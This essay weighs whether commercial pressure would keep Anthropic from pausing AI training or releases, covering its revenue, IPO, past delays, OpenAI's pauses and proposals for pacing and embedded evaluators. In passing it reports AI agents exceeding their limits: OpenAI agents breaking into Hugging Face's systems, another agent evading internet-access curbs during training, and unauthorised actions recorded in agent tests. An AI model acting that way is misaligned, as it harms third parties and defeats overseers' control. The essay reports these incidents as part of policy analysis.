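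Anthropic's other sales grew by more than whatever it lost. Revenue more than doubled in both the first and second quarters of 2026, and investors valued the company at $965 billion three months after the dispute became public. Anthropic held to its refusal before it knew how the courts would rule or how other customers would react, so the case is better evidence of its willingness to risk money than a short training delay, whose cost it could estimate in advance. The case does not show that Anthropic could survive without revenue, because most of its customers stayed.

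Anthropic also restricts how customers can use Claude for biology. According to Amodei, its filters are strict enough to block many harmless requests from scientists, because the company wants to catch as many attempts to develop biological weapons as possible. Some competitors advertise their models as more permissive. While the filters remain this strict, they reduce sales to medical researchers, a group Amodei says Anthropic cares about a lot.

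Suppliers have also tolerated disagreements with Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company's support for limits on selling advanced chips to China had caused problems with industry partners it depends on heavily. He didn't name them, but Nvidia, which makes the chips, is an obvious candidate. Nvidia still bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

### OpenAI's pauses

After serious incidents, OpenAI paused a larger part of its work than Anthropic did that autumn. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had suspended, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also postponed its largest planned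 reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent evaded limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run. It also said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any operation in which they used outside tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October.

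OpenAI's reported revenue nevertheless rose. The Business Times reported in mid-August that its run rate had passed $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March.

Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two revenue reports may not have measured the same thing, since an increase of about 75% in less than seven weeks would be extraordinary. The $1.4 trillion was a target price that no one had paid. OpenAI had also begun to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses, so customers had a new model to buy while it held back the next one.

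Still, OpenAI's experience suggests that investors can tolerate a pause of several weeks, even after an embarrassing failure. OpenAI's pause also helped Anthropic, because customers disappointed by a late Claude model could not switch to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had withheld. Anthropic's own delay might have cost it more if OpenAI had kept to its schedule.

### Releases that went ahead

Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September 2026. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes afterwards. On 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but offered Mythos only to organisations it had vetted. According to Freedom Bunker, Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had asked for "pacing, not pausing".

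Her distinction is fair. Anthropic had probably finished training Opus 5.5 before the essay appeared, and Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models. But the timing also suited Anthropic commercially, because Opus 5.5 helped restore Claude's reputation before the share sale. The releases would have looked much the same if commercial pressure had decided the schedule.

Tech Trenches argues that the products that make money all arrived on time, while no outsider can observe the postponed training run. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to begin. The article accepts that the date probably moved, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. That reasoning is sound, but it supports only the fact of a delay, since Anthropic might also have missed the date for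 technical reasons and still have described its security work truthfully.

In an older case, Anthropic released a model without fulfilling a promise it had made in 2023. That year, the company defined the safety measures for one level of dangerous capability and promised to define those for the next level before any model reached the first. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with the first level of protection but without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the next. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that its current version did define thresholds for the next level. The release followed the rules in force at the time, which Anthropic had made less demanding since 2023.

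In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was valued at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The article does not claim that money caused the change, and Anthropic attributed it to its competitors' behaviour. But that explanation does not rule out commercial pressure, because a company's fear of falling behind its competitors is partly a fear of losing customers to them.

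Calvin criticized many of Anthropic's other choices, including its compute deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its draft of a federal law that would have overridden parts of state safety laws. Amodei replied in October that the deals and the research were ordinary business from before his call for a slower pace. He admitted that the company could have handled some of the other matters better, but argued that its costly safety decisions over the past year far outweighed them.

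Mowshowitz accepts that several of these decisions were expensive. He adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that circumstances sometimes forced Anthropic to do the right thing in ways that outsiders could not see. He also doubts Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely, because Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would recognise when that point had come. The earlier pauses do little to resolve that doubt, because in most of them Anthropic needed only to decide that a particular safeguard was not ready, which is far easier than deciding that no safeguard would be enough.

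### How far the evidence goes

Rapid growth makes it hard to see what any of these decisions cost. Suppose that the summer's restrictions on training had reduced third-quarter revenue by 5%, or about $900 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 54% instead of 47%. Outsiders could not have detected that difference, because so much else affected sales that quarter. Revenue can therefore rise after a pause even if the pause lost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

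Anthropic also chose most of these pauses itself. A company is more likely to accept a delay when it has another model to sell, its competitors are behind or in trouble, or customers are already waiting for more capacity. If Anthropic had ever rejected a longer pause because it would cost too much, we probably wouldn't know. The known cases may therefore make pausing look cheaper than it would be at a less convenient time.

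The evidence is most useful for judging delays of a few weeks. Anthropic accepted several in less than two years and kept growing, and OpenAI apparently did the same. The restriction of Mythos extends the evidence to about four months, but only for a company with a lead and other models on sale. Anthropic has not withdrawn an established model, or withheld a release for long when a competitor was selling a clearly better model. In every case so far, the company kept earning new revenue to pay suppliers and staff, which it would not do in a full halt.

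## Whether commercial pressure would prevent a pause

People who say that Anthropic cannot afford to pause may mean that a pause would be costly, because Anthropic would lose profit or its shareholders would lose money. They may instead mean that it would be unaffordable, because Anthropic would run out of cash to pay its suppliers and staff before the pause ended. Or they may mean that it is unlikely, because the people in charge would rather carry on, however much cash they have.

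Anthropic could afford to stop all training and sales for a year from early 2027. It would lose at least $55 billion but still have well over $100 billion in the bank. The founders would probably refuse such a halt unless they saw an emergency. The board could also choose a halt that the company couldn't afford, if it thought the danger of continuing was worse than bankruptcy.

### Fixed bills and investors who expect growth

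In July 2026, itbb argued that nobody was in a position to stop Anthropic's next training run. itbb considered five possible checks: the company's own policy, its customers, the partners that finance its computing capacity, its public shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It concluded that none could be counted on to say "not yet to the next training run". Four months later, Anthropic's managers said just that about their next model, so a delay of some weeks was possible. But they did so voluntarily and outside their written policy, and itbb may still be right that nobody could have forced them to.

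The financial argument starts with bills that Anthropic must pay however its business is doing. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the company was counting on the stock market to help pay them, at a time when SpaceX had already raised record sums and Google and Meta were also looking for capital. New Constructs, an investment research firm, called the listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility". If investors buy the shares only because they expect fast growth, they may stop buying if the company stops growing.

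This objection was stronger in October, before the share sale. Anthropic now has enough cash for about two years of a full halt, and for much longer if it keeps selling its existing models. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article about the shares, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic therefore doesn't need new money from investors to delay training or withhold a release, but it probably couldn't afford a full halt of much more than two years without their help.

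Other critics worry more about what Anthropic's leaders will choose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but thinks this is a reason not to trust Amodei with so much power. He writes that the arc of any new technology "bends toward money", and that regulation can change what the market rewards. David Hsu of the Wharton business school said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

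*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at around the same time, said the companies were "underinvesting in safety". Staff who leave in protest are not a representative sample, because colleagues who think the company is careful enough tend to stay. Still, both men had good opportunities to see how Anthropic made decisions, and they complained that it wouldn't slow down rather than that it lacked the money to do so.

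Anthropic also has commercial reasons to pause. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, so the company might have to pay for much of the damage itself. According to the journalist Andrew Moran, advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

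If a six-week training delay lowers the chance of a $200 billion accident by one percentage point, it saves $2 billion on average, more than the $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion the delay might cost. A one-year full halt costing $55 billion would have to lower the chance by more than 27 percentage points to break even. A company that cared only about profit might therefore accept a short delay but would rarely accept a long halt. It would also ignore any damage it did not have to pay for, which would be most of the damage if the accident bankrupted it.

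### How money could shape the judgement of danger

Anthropic would have to pay for a pause only if it judged a model too dangerous, and commercial pressure could influence that judgement without anyone lying. Repeating tests only after worrying results would favour release, even if each test were fair. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the company's limit, so each test has an even chance of putting it below. If the company tests the model up to three times and stops at the first reassuring result, the model's chance of passing rises from 50% to 87.5%.

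In 2025, staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons, and Anthropic cleared the model after almost a week of further tests. That conclusion may well have been right, but an outsider would need to know whether Anthropic tests just as hard when the first results are good to judge the procedure.

AI companies' reports on their own risks raise a similar problem. Mowshowitz asks who decides what such a report must contain and whether it is good enough, and thinks that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could manipulate theirs if they wanted to. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, a California AI safety law, that is separate from its own policy. He thinks this shows that the company would, if necessary, submit one document for the law and follow another.

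That is weak evidence of bad faith, because most companies avoid promising a regulator more than the law requires. Mowshowitz himself says the risk reports often reveal things that embarrass the companies, which would be surprising if commercial interests determined everything in them.

A company can also change its mind because it has learned something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026) explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to a significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that today's models can teach researchers a great deal.

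So Amodei became more cautious while Anthropic's sales were growing quickly, which simple commercial pressure would not produce. Some readers suspected that the caution had a commercial motive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions ranging from calling the essay a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to calling for AI development to stop entirely. He takes Amodei's worries at face value and looks for weaknesses in the plan. This is more useful than questioning Amodei's motives, since a sincere essay could also help the share price.

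Several kinds of evidence would help to separate commercial influence from an honest change of mind.

| What to look at | Suggests commercial influence | Suggests an honest change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of changes | Nearly all make training or release easier | Some make it harder, even at the cost of sales |
| Timing | Rules loosen as a model is about to break them | Rules change before anyone knows how the next model will score |
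| Repeated tests | Only alarming results lead to more tests | Reassuring results get the same scrutiny |
| Outside evaluators | They see the same data and judge the danger to be greater | They reach the same conclusion |
| Internal records | Discussions of danger refer to launch dates or revenue | The private reasons match the public ones |

Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its formal policy in February 2026, but in November it delayed training and introduced a 14-day wait before new models could help build their successors. The November measures are voluntary and easier to reverse than the February change.

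The timing of one decision is evidence against commercial influence. On 10 November, just over a week before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared that it had reached its own danger threshold for automated research. A company eager to please investors could have waited until after the sale. But the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, because its promise to delay also depends on how far behind its competitors are.

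METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed this threshold by mid-July, which may mean that the company judged itself too leniently, but the case was close. Other outsiders can't easily check because, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. Amodei wrote that these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They might also be able to see why a safety rule had changed. But Mowshowitz says that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Unless evaluators get that access, much of the evidence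 in the table will stay inside Anthropic.

Lenient judgement is most likely to stop Anthropic from delaying training or withholding a release, because those decisions require someone to judge a model dangerous before it has harmed anyone. Once a model is on sale, customers, outside researchers and governments can find problems that Anthropic would have more difficulty explaining away, though the model may already have done harm by then.

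### Leaving the lead to less careful companies

Anthropic gives a non-financial reason not to stop alone. When it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it argued that if a careful developer stopped, AI development might be left to careless ones. Amodei had made a similar point in an essay a month earlier. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads that essay as a commitment to keep racing because others will go ahead anyway.

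The argument holds only if other companies would keep advancing after Anthropic stopped, the company that took the lead would be less careful, and Anthropic would lose influence by falling behind.

There is good evidence that other companies would continue. The Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker. But Amodei admits that a company at the front "accelerates the field", so Anthropic's rivals might slow down a little if it stopped.

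It is less clear that the new leader would be more careless. OpenAI, the most obvious candidate, paused more of its work this autumn than Anthropic did, although it had also had the worse incident. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions when it tested AI agents in late July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, according to Freedom Bunker. One set of tests is not enough to rank whole companies, but Anthropic cannot assume that its rivals' models are more dangerous than its own.

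Amodei bases the claim about influence on what he calls the Race to the Top, in which good safety practices spread because they help a company attract staff and customers. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. He says in a footnote that this still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards more powerful AI as well as to be careful. If he is right, Anthropic would lose some influence by pausing, but it would also stop doing some harm.

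In his September essay, Amodei proposed a way to slow down without giving up the lead. He gave two reasons for urgency: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support.
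3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that both sides comply.

Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was proposing only longer delays before training and release. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, The Indian Express reports. In November he went further and asked for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had also improved, according to the Associated Press.

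Competition from China is a stronger argument against a long American halt than against a delay of a few months. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company waited three months, most or all of them would still be ahead. Alberto considers China too far behind for pacing to threaten the West's position. But at least one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, so the lead may sometimes be smaller than either man assumes.

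### Fear of careless rivals and fear of lost sales

Anthropic's worry about leaving the lead to someone reckless is not purely commercial, since a research laboratory without shareholders could share it. But a company that fears losing customers also has reason to watch its rivals. Amodei mentions both concerns together when he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

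Safety and commercial concerns would lead Anthropic to different decisions if a company with equally good safeguards overtook it. Anthropic's safety argument would give it little reason to hurry, but its commercial interest would be as strong as ever. If Anthropic still refused to pause, fear of losing customers would be the better explanation.

Safety and commercial reasons for staying competitive can lead to different decisions about selling a finished model. To stay technically ahead of a careless rival, Anthropic has to keep training and doing research, but it doesn't have to sell its newest model to everyone. Its safety argument therefore weighs against delaying training or halting completely, but barely against withholding a release or withdrawing a model. If Anthropic released a dangerous model and cited its rivals as the reason, it would mainly be protecting its revenue.

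Anthropic has enough cash to train its next model without the revenue from any single release. But over several years it needs sales to pay for the chips that keep it ahead, because its supplier bills rise steeply from late 2027. In the spring of 2026 it held back Mythos while it continued to sell its older models, which shows that when it has a lead, it can withhold a new model without halting other sales.

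Mowshowitz would like Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant took part. If Amodei said yes, fear of rivals would be his main reason for carrying on. His November essay suggests that he would say no, since he also objects that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely, and both objections would remain if every rival stopped.

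Anthropic's fear of careless rivals is a reason not to pause that is separate from commercial pressure, but Anthropic profits from believing it. Its claims that competitors are behind or careless therefore deserve the same outside checking as its claims about its own models.

### Cash, founder control and the freedom to stop

Amodei says commercial success makes it easier for Anthropic to do the right thing. On the day its shares began trading, he promised that the company would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times. He argued that the listing had strengthened both Anthropic's finances and its resolve.

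The proceeds of the offering and the founders' majority of votes support this claim. If the founders wanted to delay training or withhold a release, neither a lack of cash nor a shareholder vote would stop them. Moran reports that Amodei also spoke that day of improving the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". That promise would be hard to keep, since Anthropic made its most expensive known sacrifice, restricting Mythos, while it was winning.

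Eleven days later, Anthropic announced its training delay and its shares rose by almost 16%. The rise is poor evidence that investors would welcome a longer delay, because it had several possible causes. Jeong (정, 2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a South Korean market report, says that some analysts thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company. If investors reward caution, Anthropic is freer to pause than its critics believe. But Jeong also mentions bargain hunters buying shares that had recently traded below their offer price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists the shares' addition to MSCI's global indexes that day, reports of a coming Anthropic announcement about encryption, and speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations.

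Success also gives Anthropic more to lose. With two years of cash, a company worth $1 billion and one worth $1.4 trillion could survive the same halt, but the larger company would have far more shareholders to disappoint and far larger contracts to honour. Quartz reports that in January 2026, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". In September, he wrote that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". He has not explained why Anthropic would escape pressure he expects to affect the rest of the industry, though he could point to the company's public purpose and its founders' control.

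The prospectus also seems more cautious about sacrifice than Amodei's remarks on listing day. Mowshowitz reads it as ruling out a unilateral slowdown and making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of Anthropic's business plan. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. A month later, according to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

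These statements are compatible if Anthropic intends AI to do most of the research while people stay in charge. But the business plan and the safety promise would then both depend on where Anthropic draws the line between "most" and "full", and its managers would decide that under commercial pressure.

Mowshowitz's reading turned out to be slightly too strong. Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had chosen to delay pre-training by more than a month without waiting for its competitors, and the 14-day wait followed in November. But he is right about larger measures. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has imposed only 14 days on itself.

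In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver needs to stop the car.

Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. At Anthropic's present limit of 14 days each, the waits would add up to 84 days, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Waits of 60 to 90 days would come closer, adding up to 12 to 18 months. All these figures may overstate the delay, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for research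 during each wait.

Despite the gap, Anthropic may be able to afford a longer wait. Its existing models would stay on sale, so its bills would be no harder to pay than during any other delay in training. But rivals could use the time to overtake it, and Amodei's preference for a law that binds everyone suggests that he is unwilling for Anthropic to take that risk alone. Anthropic could give stronger evidence that he would keep his listing-day promise by adopting the 60-day wait before any law required it.
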